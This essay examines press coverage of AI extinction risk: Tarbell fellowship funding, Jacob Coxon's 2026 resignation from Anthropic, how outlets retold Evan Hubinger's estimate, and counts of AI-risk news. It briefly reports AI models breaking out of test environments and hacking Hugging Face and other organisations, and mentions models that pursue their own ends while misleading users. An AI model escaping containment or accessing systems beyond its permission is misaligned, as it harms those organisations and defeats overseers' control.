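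Tarbell also recruits from the effective altruism movement, among other places. *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open*, a notice on the movement's discussion forum, asked for people who "are thinking deeply about the implications of transformative artificial intelligence" and said that journalists can "drive engagement with specific policy proposals". That phrase fits poorly with the warning in *The Case for Journalism on AI* that journalism differs from advocacy and may not suit people who only want to promote a solution.

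Still, Tarbell doesn't seem to require agreement with its donors. Roose had disputed Yudkowsky's odds in his profile of him, and Roose's show received the larger of the first two grants. Roose takes the subject seriously, and that may be all Tarbell selects for. Reporters who consider the extinction argument a marketing stunt would be less likely to apply, so the center could end up with few such fellows without rejecting any.

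Critics also disagree about what the donors want. Briceno (2026), in the Fox News report *Top media outlets fail to disclose who is bankrolling their AI reporters*, stresses that an Anthropic investor backs Tarbell. Schachtel says both that Moskovitz's circle wants AI slowed down and that Anthropic would profit from regulation that kept out competitors. A donor motivated only by fear of AI would want tough reporting on Anthropic, while one protecting an investment would want reporters to leave the company alone. Comparing how fellows write about Anthropic and OpenAI would be a first step toward telling which motive is at work.

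Donors can also fund an outlet directly. Open Philanthropy gave The Argument $1 million in June 2025 for journalism on "abundance, progress, and economic growth". The magazine later published a favourable review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. A reader of the review might want to know about the grant, even though its stated purpose had nothing to do with extinction.

### Two names on a TIME cover

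Perrigo wrote TIME's 15 September cover story, *The AI Tipping Point* (2026), with Harry Booth and Naomi Nix. The story began with Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, and the cover showed a chatbot window containing the question "How dangerous are you?" (La Nación, *La impactante tapa de la revista Time*, 2026). The same day, Schachtel posted on X that Tarbell funded two of the three reporters and that TIME had not told its readers. The conservative site Townhall (2026) named the two as Booth and Perrigo and repeated the accusation, though it wrote that TIME had "reportedly" left out the tie. Six weeks earlier, Fox had accused TIME and the Verge of failing to disclose who paid their AI reporters.

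The critics offered little evidence for the two ties. Tarbell lists TIME among its past hosts, and Booth joined the magazine in 2024, which is consistent with a fellowship but doesn't establish one. The evidence about Perrigo is weaker. Schachtel wrote that Tarbell funds him, while Townhall wrote only that he is "affiliated" with it, a word that could describe someone who once spoke at a training session. Neither explained the connection or quoted a reply from TIME or Tarbell. The closest thing to a reply is an earlier statement to the Washington Examiner by Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, that fellows and their newsrooms "maintain complete autonomy from Tarbell".

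On the fellowship's present schedule, someone who started at a newsroom in September 2024 and stayed the extra year would have left Tarbell's payroll by the summer of 2026, before the cover appeared. In the August memo, TIME's editors announced that Booth was becoming a staff writer and didn't mention Tarbell. If he did arrive as a fellow, the case for telling readers was strongest while the center was paying him, but a tie that had ended only months before would still deserve a brief disclosure. Under its policy, *Our advertising principles*, the AI newsletter Understanding AI treats a sponsor as recent for a year and discloses the relationship whenever a story mentions that sponsor.

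Even a proven tie wouldn't show that Tarbell's funding led to the cover. TIME ran a cover about extinction in 2023, before Booth arrived, and many outlets without Tarbell fellows covered Coxon's resignation. Townhall itself concedes that the concerns about AI may have some basis.

The better argument for disclosure is that keeping quiet about funding invites suspicion. Mint's *Time Magazine's ‘AI Tipping Point’ cover sparks debate online* quotes a reader who called the story "completely one sided", almost as if someone had paid for it. A disclosure might not have changed that reader's mind, but others would have first learned about the money from the magazine rather than from its critics.

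In a more awkward case, an NBC News fellow reported accusations that OpenAI was using legal tactics to silence its opponents, including the Future of Life Institute. NBC told readers that Tarbell paid the fellow's salary and that the institute partly funded Tarbell. The second fact is the useful one, because most people have never heard of Tarbell and learn nothing from its name.

### Money and access from the AI companies

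Newsrooms also do business with the companies they report on. In 2024, TIME and Vox Media, the Verge's publisher, signed agreements that let OpenAI use their articles. TIME and the Verge are the two outlets that Fox accused of hiding money they got from donors worried about AI. News Corp also signed an agreement with OpenAI that year, which could be worth more than $250 million over five years, according to the Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns. That is nearly ten times the total that Manifund's database shows Tarbell receiving. The New York Times has had an opposing financial interest since December 2023, when it sued OpenAI and Microsoft for using its articles without permission.

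A licensing agreement affects a reporter less directly than a fellowship does, since the money goes to the publisher and the reporter may never think about it. But the publisher wants the agreement renewed, so it has a reason to hesitate over an investigation that could damage the relationship. That motive alone doesn't show that any editor has acted on it.

AI companies also fund fellowships. The Lenfest Institute's *Lenfest AI Fellow spotlight* carries a banner announcing that the institute, which supports local news, is expanding its AI fellowship with OpenAI's help. The fellow it profiles is an engineer who works out how small newspapers can use AI. OpenAI is helping to make newsrooms depend on its kind of product, rather than paying him to write about the company.

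Access to AI companies may matter more than either. In the memo, TIME's editors boasted of "unprecedented access inside the company" for an August cover story on OpenAI. They also boasted of a March cover story on Anthropic, which Booth co-wrote after reporting from inside the company. The editors listed AI events in Davos, Cannes, New York and San Francisco, which need prominent guests. A company can refuse to let a reporter back in, and AI companies already supply many of the people journalists quote.

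These pressures don't simply offset Tarbell's. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the extinction statement, so a magazine can please an AI company and print warnings of catastrophe in the same article. It is more likely to leave out whether that company is handling the danger as well as it claims. Tarbell says it puts that kind of reporting first, which counts in its favour even if one distrusts its donors.

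Few outlets have rules that cover both kinds of money. Understanding AI refuses sponsorship from companies it is likely to cover, such as Anthropic and Nvidia, and keeps sponsors away from stories about their own industry or lobbying interests. But Tarbell supported the work of its reporter Kai Williams until the newsletter took over his salary, according to Understanding AI's *We're building a different kind of AI newsroom*. Tarbell's main donor also funds groups that work on AI policy, and an advertiser with that interest would have had trouble meeting the newsletter's sponsorship rules.

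### What would show that funding changes coverage

The nearest thing to a study is the Washington Examiner's review of articles by the 2025 fellows. It found that safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects, but it gave no counts and did not compare the fellows with other AI reporters, who may have written about the same things that year. The topics it lists also fit the accusation poorly. Fellows wrote about chatbots and self-harm, deepfakes, cheating, bigotry in AI models and the energy that data centres use. People who dismiss the extinction argument often want these present harms covered. Only one topic on the list, models that pursue their own ends while misleading users, bears closely on the extinction argument.

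Williams's change of employer allows a better test, though a very small one. Coders who didn't know the dates could record how many of the argument's five steps each of his articles includes, before and after the change, and whether anyone disputes them. His newsletter and readers are the same in both periods, but the news about AI will have changed. And because Tarbell had picked him, the comparison could detect pressure from being on its payroll but would miss the effect of its choice of journalists, which is what Schachtel complains about.

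Comparing fellows' stories with those of colleagues at the same outlet would detect both effects, provided the stories covered the same events. Otherwise, any difference might only reflect editors' tendency to assign AI stories to the fellows.

The most convincing comparison would use people and stories that Tarbell almost funded. Some applicants reach the final interviews but narrowly miss a place, and many of them presumably keep working as journalists. If fellows later write about extinction no differently from these applicants, the fellowship itself has probably changed little, although both groups would still have passed Tarbell's first screening. Researchers could also use the scores that judges give to story pitches to check whether pitches just below the cutoff were published anyway, and how those stories turned out. No one seems to have published either comparison. Outside researchers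 would need Tarbell's permission because it holds the names and scores.

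## The September 2026 resignation of Jacob Coxon

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced in a thread on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns from enormous amounts of text. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an Axios interview with Coxon, that the thread had more than 115 million views by the next evening. Other researchers had resigned with similar warnings, but most people outside the field never heard about them.

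### From a thread to the opinion pages

Coxon coordinated an exclusive story with The Wall Street Journal before he posted his thread, according to *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (Lambert, 2026), an essay in the newsletter Interconnects. In the thread, Coxon wrote that those who make AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that this was not a marketing stunt. He also said that many executives and senior researchers phrase things for the press so as "to sound sensible", but that he hears the same people express fear privately. Yeni Şafak quoted this passage at length in *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*.

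Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), publicly agreed with Coxon within a day. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," he wrote of the chance that AI kills all humans. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. In a second post, he said that the risk from present models was low and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. HuffPost Greece's *Πάνω από 10% η πιθανότητα η ΑΙ να «σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* (2026) reproduced both posts in English.

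On 9 September Hinton told the BBC's Newsnight that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable", and the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, answered, "Wow. Oh my god." Coxon talked to Axios the same day, and to Wired, CBS News and CNN around that time. Within a week Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Anthropic's Dario Amodei had all called for slower development. Amodei set out his view of the risks in an essay and said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said he admired Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible.

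By 14 September, columnists were writing about the coverage as well as the claim. TIME published its cover story a day later, and Coxon appeared on Fox News late that month. In November, critics were still publishing complaints about the press.

### What Coxon told reporters

Coxon stated his conclusion bluntly but gave reporters few reasons for it. *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026), published by the Nigerian business site Nairametrics, quoted more of his thread than most coverage did. Coxon expected "superhuman systems that can hack anything" and that acquire real power and resources. This prediction covers the first step of the existential-risk argument and hints at the fourth, in which people fail to stop the systems. He also questioned whether anyone should train a superintelligent system without a rigorous understanding of how it works,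 which touches on the second step. The passages reporters quoted don't explain why such a system would turn against people.

His interviews didn't fill the gap. Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026) reports that he told CBS News a super advanced intelligence "will be smart enough to kill us". That claim is about ability, but a doubtful viewer would also want to know about motive. When CNN asked him how extinction might happen, he pointed to a July incident in which OpenAI's models, during a cybersecurity test, escaped a closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models were pursuing a testing goal, so Coxon could have used the incident to explain how a system with an ordinary goal comes to do things nobody wanted. A follow-up question might have prompted that explanation.

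His complaint about the companies was clearer. Stanciuc (2026) summarised it in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, for the technology site The Next Web. Coxon thought the safety work was real but too weak for the pressure on it. He said researchers who saw the hazards carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped, and he thought private companies shouldn't make this decision alone. He suggested that the companies coordinate, perhaps with a temporary ban on making models more capable. A reader could accept all of that and still put the chance of extinction at 1 percent, but most headlines were about extinction.

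Mills's headline called Coxon a whistleblower, a label he rejects because he revealed no company secrets. In the same article, he says he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but worried that it would because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". A reader who saw only the word "whistleblower" would probably have assumed he had caught Anthropic doing something wrong.

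### Why this resignation travelled

Nobody has measured why the thread spread so far, so every explanation is partly conjecture. Some rest on better-established facts than others.

Days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic said that three versions of its model Claude had got into the systems of three organisations during tests, and Meta acknowledged a hack by its own AI tools. In July, more than 1,300 people at AI companies had signed a letter asking the American government to help create ways to pace AI development. Lambert thinks these events had made people more receptive to long-running warnings about AI risk by September. The timing is consistent with his explanation, but also with any other that relies on the events of that summer.

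Hubinger's reply gave reporters a second source, who was more senior than Coxon and still worked at the company. Several outlets put Hubinger in the headline and mentioned Coxon further down, including CBS News in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* and Fox Business in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (McGreevy, 2026). This is reasonable evidence that editors wanted his confirmation and the 10% figure. It is weaker evidence about what drove the 115 million views, since people on X were reading and sharing Coxon's own words.

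Coxon's obscurity may also have helped. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* describes a man with barely any online footprint, whose friends hadn't thought him especially likely to quit for ethical reasons. A former colleague called him a "normal researcher". Reporters couldn't present him as a prophet with followers, as they had Yudkowsky. But being unknown also has drawbacks. Lambert says some of Coxon's opponents went after his account metadata and personal life, and Hinton's resignation made news in 2023 because he was famous.

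Coxon also had help. He says he decided on his own, then asked friends and members of the AI safety community for advice, and researchers at nonprofits quickly amplified his posts. Lambert suspects, but doesn't claim to know, that Coxon shared his plan in group chats beforehand and asked people to spread it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI earlier and now forecasts AI's development, appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day. Lambert calls the result "opportunistic media coordination" and doesn't think it was a mass political campaign, since nobody involved, including Coxon, expected it to go so far. The same nonprofits had warned of catastrophe for years without drawing this much attention, so their help can't fully explain it.

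The phrase "gambling with our lives" was short enough for a headline, and both Nairametrics and The Next Web used it in theirs. Kate Devlin, a professor of AI and society at King's College London, says more generally that such claims always get huge coverage because they tap into primal fears. But Coxon's predecessors are not well known, which suggests that such claims do not always get huge coverage.

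Joe Benton, one of those predecessors, left Anthropic's safety team in late August, after the July incidents, and later wrote on X that "we may not survive this". He and Coxon had been on the same British team at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Benton's departure set off no similar reaction, so the incidents and a blunt warning from an insider can't have been enough to cause one. Coxon's resignation also had the exclusive story, the accusation against two named companies and Hubinger's reply, but a single pair of cases can't show which of these mattered.

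### Hubinger's estimate, retold

Hubinger said that, in his personal view, the chance was above 10 percent over the next decade. He said in a separate post that he was worried about future systems, which a reporter working from the first post could easily miss.

Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* kept every condition and added that Anthropic had not officially adopted the figure. Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* and BOL News' *Anthropic researcher warns AI could wipe out human within a decade* also reported that Hubinger considered present models low-risk. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* for the local news site SFist, kept the low present risk but dropped "more than" and added "without proper safeguards", which isn't in either of Hubinger's posts. Life.hu's *Az AI nem csak a munkánkat veheti el, kicsúszhat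 a kezeink közül* (2026) took the story from another Hungarian site, which had taken it from the BBC. It still says that the estimate isn't about current models, but omits the ten-year period.

CBS News quoted most of Hubinger's first post and left out the second. It described superintelligence as "still-theoretical", which helps, but it reported the July hacks a few paragraphs later, and readers could easily have thought Hubinger meant the models that did the hacking. The Greek business site Insider.gr omitted the low present risk too. Its headline put *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* ("AI will kill all humans") in quotation marks, although neither man had said that.

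| Outlet | Chance given in the headline | Low risk from present models | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Express | None ("could kill") | Kept | Says the figure isn't Anthropic's |
| Outlook India | None ("could", as a question) | Kept | None |
| HuffPost Greece | Over 10% | Kept | None |
| BOL News | None ("could wipe out") | Kept | Doesn't call the estimate personal |
| Life.hu | None ("could") | Kept | Drops the ten-year period |
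| SFist (Maxwell) | 10% | Kept | Adds "without proper safeguards" |
| CBS News | More than 10% | Left out | None |
| Insider.gr | None ("will kill") | Left out | The article itself says "could" and gives the figure |

Six of the eight stories kept the reassurance, whereas only one in five news stories kept a press release's caveat in the health study by Adams and colleagues. But these eight aren't a random sample, and Hubinger's second post was news in itself, while a caveat in a press release seldom is. None of the eight mentioned the low present risk in the headline.

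Hubinger's second post also named recursive self-improvement as the way he expected the danger to arise, so outlets that left out the post omitted both his reassurance and his reason for concern.

Other headlines changed the claim in different ways. Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* asked why companies couldn't act "despite knowing" that AI could kill all humans within the next decade, which presents a guess as knowledge. The web title of McGreevy's article began "Senior Anthropic official admits", as though Hubinger had been hiding an established fact. Chen (2026), in *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, attributed Hubinger's number to Coxon and combined it with Coxon's earlier date, though the summary under the headline kept the two men's claims separate. Auton AI News, which published that article, is a minor site, so the headline is better evidence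 of how such an error happens than of what most people read.

CBS News and Tom's Hardware, in *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, both used the word "could" after the percentage. Taken literally, a 10 percent chance that AI could kill everyone is a weaker claim than a 10 percent chance that it will, and Hubinger seems to have meant the stronger one.

Critics of the coverage also made mistakes. Natasha Lennard of The Intercept asked whether Silicon Valley's leaders really think frontier models are "likely" to kill all humans, as a senior Anthropic employee had warned. But the employee, Hubinger, had put the chance above 10 percent and was talking about models that don't exist yet. Jones (2026) complained in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* that journalists "parrot the round numbers," after rounding Hubinger's "more than 10 percent" to 10 in the previous paragraph.

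Some people thought Hubinger shouldn't have given a number at all. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that journalists hear "10%" from the head of alignment science and assume it's an expert estimate, although nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* likewise says the percentage makes guesswork look like mathematics. Both are right that the number is a guess. But without it, readers wouldn't know whether "could kill all humans" meant one chance in ten or one in a million, and Lambert, for example, considers complete extinction too improbable to be worth discussing.

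Reporters could have compared Hubinger's estimate with other people's. The median researcher in the newest AI Impacts survey gave 10 percent, but the question included a permanent loss of human power and set no ten-year limit. Hubinger gave a higher chance to a narrower outcome in a shorter time, so he is considerably more worried than the typical researcher.

### What critics wanted reporters to ask

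The science writer Philip Ball accepts that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere, but in Ball (2026), *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, he blames the interviewers. When Coxon answered CNN's question with the Hugging Face incident, Ball thinks the interviewer should have replied "so that's it?", because anyone who followed the news could have told the same story. He also complains that nobody seemed curious about how Hubinger got his number. Ball objects, too, to the phrase "gone rogue", which many outlets used for the OpenAI models. He cites Melanie Mitchell, who points out that OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking and had inadvertently left the models a route to the internet. OpenAI's staff could have switched the models off at any time if they had been paying attention.

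Mitchell's account is a good reason to avoid the word "rogue", but it's less reassuring than Ball suggests. According to Singal's *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, OpenAI didn't notice the break-in until Hugging Face reported it. The fourth step of the argument is about whether people would notice in time.

Ball expanded on his case in Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. He thinks reporters assumed that the people who make the technology know best. In the same piece, the linguist Emily Bender makes a related complaint about how journalists decided who counted as an expert. She says they too readily believed industry insiders, whether hopeful or afraid, and either ignored critics or put them in a "sceptics box".

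Ball's interviewers could have raised an objection like Lambert's. Hubinger's fear depends on AI rapidly improving itself. Lambert expects much smaller gains than people at the companies do, because human decisions and limited resources will still slow the work, and because models that are superhuman at mathematics still lack intuition and creativity. An interviewer could have put that objection to either man in one question, and the answer would have told viewers more than the reaction "wow" did.

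The technology writer Karl Bode is much harsher in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (2026). He says the press spent weeks telling the public, on "zero evidence", that software had gained human-level awareness and was about to kill everyone. He calls Coxon's warning belated, mocks his four months at Anthropic, and notes that no journalist asked how Coxon had voted, even after Coxon praised Donald Trump's deal-making on Fox News. Bode thinks the real story was corruption and corporate power, which media owners would rather not cover.

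Bode's demand for evidence is fair. But he describes Coxon's main concern as software that has already become sentient and escaped human control. Coxon's quoted warnings are about what systems will soon be able to do, so rebutting a claim about sentience doesn't answer them. The mockery also leaves out Coxon's time at OpenAI, which makes up most of his three years in the industry.

In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) declines to guess what the executives believe. She argues that, whatever they believe, talk of extinction gives them a convenient way to avoid known harms, and that it arrived just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms. Readers may reasonably ask who benefits from a change of subject, but the timing is weak evidence of a plan. The chief executives she names spoke up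 after Coxon's thread had already made extinction the week's news, when silence would have been odd.

*The Media Is Failing Us* (Torres, 2026) lists seven questions that it says every journalist covering the subject should be able to answer. Émile Torres wants reporters to learn the word TESCREAL, an acronym for seven overlapping ideologies, including rationalism and effective altruism. Torres, who belonged to the movement for ten years and now opposes it, says these ideologies share the aim of filling the universe with digital descendants of humanity. Torres says the media give a platform to people, including Coxon, without explaining any of this.

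Torres thinks that even a superintelligence that did what its makers wanted would probably end the human species by replacing it. Reporters could immediately start asking sources what they mean by "existential risk", which is one of the seven questions. Torres says the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term for anything that would prevent a vast posthuman future, so a source who uses it may not mean that everyone dies. Hubinger avoided this ambiguity by writing "kill all humans". Knowing the movement's history is less helpful for judging whether Hubinger is right.

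The standfirst of Hugh Linehan's Irish Times column *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* (2026) says that the coverage leaves readers "uncomfortably short on answers". Readers would naturally ask the question in his title after two weeks of stories about who Coxon was, who agreed with him and who didn't. They had learned a lot about the people involved and rather little about why an AI would cause human extinction. Singal also thinks it is an exceptionally difficult time for an average person to follow the subject.

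The news site Zeteo commissioned an essay from each side of the debate, one by Nate Soares and one by the Canadian critic Paris Marx. Readers had to subscribe to read both in full.

### Whether the warnings are marketing

Marx's contribution appeared under a title that puts the charge plainly, Marx, *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, and continues "So It Can Fill Its Pockets". Mark O'Connell's standfirst in the Irish Times, for O'Connell (2026), *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us*, says apocalyptic ideas serve the industry's "abysmal hunger for investment capital". People who make this charge seldom set out all of its premises. It needs roughly these:

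1. Saying that AI could kill everyone makes it look powerful.
2. Looking powerful helps AI companies, either by attracting money or by winning them regulation that keeps out smaller rivals.
3. This benefit is greater than the damage the warnings do to the companies.
4. The people who give the warnings are after that benefit.
5. The public should therefore disbelieve them.

Few people dispute that the warnings can make AI look powerful. Jones calls the technique "criti-hype", meaning exaggerated self-criticism that promotes the technology. Big Technology rejects the charge that the warnings are marketing, but acknowledges that a product that might kill everyone can sound so powerful that customers have to buy it.

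The supposed benefit depends on who is making the accusation. Marx and O'Connell mean investment. AI's boosters, who want faster development, see Coxon's exit as part of a coordinated plot to get global rules that favour the biggest companies. Bode, who despises those companies, also expects protectionist laws. Both benefits could be real, but they conflict, since investors generally dislike rules that slow a company's growth. The biggest companies would get both only if the rules did more harm to their competitors than to them.

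Big Technology's main reply is that the warnings hurt the AI companies. Politicians responded with calls for hearings and pauses, just when the companies needed rapid growth to justify their valuations and prepare to sell shares to the public. "If it's a marketing attempt, it's a massive failure," Big Technology wrote. Lennard herself mentions that AI shares had fallen in recent days. A few days of share prices prove little, but the fall weighs somewhat against the claim that the warnings are marketing aimed at investors.

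The reply does not rebut a theory described in Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, that the companies want to slow down because they are spending heavily on a race none of them can win. If so, a pause would benefit them. The article lists this theory among the "corporate conspiracies" that have crowded out discussion of the risk itself, and offers no evidence for the theory.

The charge is weakest as an account of Coxon's motives. He left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic equity vested, and told Mills that he had nothing to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still holds equity in OpenAI, which Mills reported in the article, but her headline said only that he "gave up his equity". Coxon would profit if warnings of extinction raised the value of AI companies generally, but would presumably lose money if they led to the ban he suggested. He may also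 gain in other ways. Big Technology points out that people who speak out against AI companies can get podcast appearances, book deals and jobs at campaign groups.

Coxon's loss of equity doesn't show that Hubinger or Amodei, who still work at Anthropic, are sincere. Hubinger's statement is some evidence that he is, since a company trying to impress customers would be unlikely to tell them it has no plan for controlling its future product. Amodei has more at stake, and he could benefit from warnings that make Anthropic look like the responsible company. He could also believe those warnings, since people often sincerely believe things that suit their interests. Lennard's version of the charge allows for this because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. But it shows only that the warnings are useful to the companies, which is no reason to think them false.

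Coxon's remark about how executives talk to the press suggests a way to test the charge. If the warnings were marketing, the people giving them should sound more frightened in public than in private. Coxon says he saw the opposite, and Hubinger endorsed the post in which he said so. Torres, a critic of the industry, also thinks the belief is real, and says the companies were founded to bring about a utopia before profit became important. All three are or were insiders, and their word isn't proof. Reporters can check this better than most people, because former employees will talk to them and internal messages sometimes become public through court cases.

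Even a proven motive wouldn't establish the last premise. A company that sells smoke alarms profits from warnings about fire, but house fires are still a real danger. The motive would be a good reason to ask Hubinger for his evidence, but a reporter should have asked for it anyway.

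## Counts of what the news says about AI risk

Karl Bode complained that the press spent weeks in the autumn of 2026 telling people that software was about to kill them. Researchers could partly test this by counting stories, but nobody seems to have published a count that includes September 2026. The newest count came out in October 2026, but its articles stop in September 2024, two years before Jacob Coxon resigned. Two larger counts stop in October 2024. They can still help test Freethink's older complaint that the press dwelt on the apocalypse after ChatGPT came out.

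### How much AI news is about extinction

The broadest count is by Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They gathered 42,853 English-language articles about AI from news sites in 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. OpenAI's model GPT-4o listed the harms that each article mentioned, and 16,312 articles mentioned at least one. The model then gave each harm a single label from a list that the researchers had refined by sorting 1,060 harms by hand. They compared six kinds of risk:

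| Kind of risk | Share of the articles that mention a harm |
|---|---|
| Societal (such as lost jobs, deception and election interference) | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related (such as privacy and discrimination) | 32.9% |
| Cognitive (such as over-reliance and emotional harm) | 14.2% |
| Content safety (such as abusive or sexual material) | 8.3% |
| Existential (human extinction or the collapse of civilisation) | 7.2% |
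| Environmental | 1.9% |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because an article can mention several harms. Existential risk's share also depends on the denominator. The risk appears in 7 percent of the articles that mention a harm, but in under 3 percent of all AI articles in the sample. It accounts for 3.5 percent of the 47,731 separate harms the model listed.

The researchers had twelve kinds of risk but dropped six because the model had missed too many of the examples that human coders placed in them. One of the dropped kinds, which covers malfunctions and unsafe uses, made up 14 percent of all harms, twice the share of cognitive risks. Existential risk comes fifth in the table but ninth among all twelve by number of harms.

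The published instructions to the model also mistakenly define existential threats in terms of unequal access to AI, which matches the paper's definition of ethical risks. The model seems to have relied on the label rather than the definition, since it found 95 percent of the harms that human coders had classified as existential. But about a quarter of the harms it classified as existential belonged in other categories, so the 7 percent is more likely to be too high than too low.

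This is fairly good evidence that extinction was a minor subject in AI news over those 34 months as a whole. It is weaker evidence against Freethink, because a few weeks of heavy coverage in 2023 could still leave a low average over 34 months. The count also isn't weighted by prominence, so an article about school software that quotes one frightening line from Geoffrey Hinton counts as much as TIME's cover story on the end of humanity. An article that ridicules the idea may count too, since the model listed harms without recording whether the writer believed in them. None of these studies recorded how many of the argument's five steps an article explained.

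### One article under two schemes

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) is a second count by the same three researchers, covering the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. It used much the same method over the same period and found 12,385 articles that mentioned a harm. This time the categories came from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that merges 56 earlier lists of AI risks. None of its seven broad categories is existential risk. Extinction falls mostly under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", which appeared in 14 percent of the Australian articles, 20 percent of the American ones and 21 percent of the Israeli ones.

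Suppose a newspaper prints this invented story:

> A driverless taxi company said yesterday that its cars had stalled in heavy rain for the third time this month. The drivers' union said the cars would put 4,000 people out of work. At a hearing on the company's licence, a computer scientist told councillors that far more capable AI could one day pursue its own goals and wipe out humanity.

The two studies would probably sort it like this:

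| Harm in the story | 27-country study | Six-country study |
|---|---|---|
| Cars stall in the rain | System and operational (dropped from the comparison) | AI system safety, failures and limitations |
| Drivers lose their jobs | Societal | Socioeconomic and environmental |
| AI wipes out humanity | Existential | AI system safety, failures and limitations |

If an editor cut the story's last sentence, the first study's existential count would no longer include it, but its category in the second study would not change because of the stalled cars. Using the American 20 percent as a measure of extinction coverage would therefore overstate that coverage, perhaps several times over.

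The two studies also can't confirm each other as independent studies could, because they have the same authors, cover the same period, and used the same database of articles and the same model to analyze them.

### Countries and politics

In the 27-country study, existential risk accounted for about 9 percent of the articles that mention a harm in Europe and the Middle East, the highest shares of any region. The share was 6.7 percent in North America and lowest in Africa. Because the researchers collected only news in English, British and Irish outlets supplied 87 percent of the European articles, and Israeli outlets supplied almost all of those from the Middle East.

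Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk somewhat more often than left-leaning ones (9.1 percent against 6.8 percent), even though some conservative critics of the Tarbell Center treat its AI coverage as a left-wing billionaire's project. The most striking figure, 23.1 percent for right-leaning outlets in Australia and New Zealand, is nearly worthless because it could come from as few as three articles out of 13.

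The six-country study compared US outlets by political leaning, using Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings of 69 outlets. Right-leaning outlets raised discrimination and toxic content in 36 percent of their articles, compared with 25 percent for left-leaning ones. The right-leaning outlets often complained that chatbots were biased against conservatives, while the left-leaning ones described lenders' software turning down applicants of colour.

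Similarly, on system safety, Allaham and colleagues describe right-leaning outlets as writing about AI that might destroy humanity, and left-leaning ones as writing about ChatGPT's flimsy safeguards. They give examples of this difference but no counts. Right-leaning outlets also supplied only about 6 percent of the American articles, and most of those came from sites such as Hot Air, NewsBusters and the Daily Caller.

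The newest study, *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026), examines whether American coverage of AI is unusually gloomy. It compares 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Two language models wrote down the lesson that each of 8,924 AI articles seemed to teach. The North American articles were 15 percentage points more likely than the others to teach caution, a category that includes ethics and regulation as well as danger.

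But North American newspapers were more negative about other subjects too. The models rated about 33 percent of their AI articles as negative, and about 41 percent of their other articles. In the other regions, the figures were 13 to 15 percent for AI articles and 15 to 25 percent for the rest.

When Piper and Pearman adjusted for how negative the articles were, the 15-point gap shrank to 5 points. That adjustment probably overcorrects, since danger itself makes a story more negative, and adjusting for negativity therefore also removes some of the caution. The comparison with other news doesn't have this problem.

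### Who gets quoted

In 2018 the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, at Oxford, counted the sources in British coverage of AI. Nielsen, later the institute's director, reports in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* that 33 percent of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Nearly 60 percent of the articles were tied to a company's product, initiative or announcement.

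Other counts found that a few people dominate the coverage. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) cites one in which ten scholars took up 70 percent of the space that American and British media gave to AI academics. It also cites a study of 3,098 articles published by four American and British outlets over 11 years. Cade Metz wrote more than 200 of them, so a source who refused to talk to him, as some rationalists recommend, would have been left out of about one article in 15.

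An article's tone is related to the sources it quotes. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, studied 208 articles from the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, published between July 2021 and June 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Three graduate students checked each article for 40 features, including whether it stressed AI's benefits or its costs and whether the people it quoted were invested in the product under discussion. University researchers describing their own system counted as invested, as did company staff.

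| Who the article quotes | Number of articles | Mostly benefits | Mostly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people invested in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| Those people and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Only others, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |

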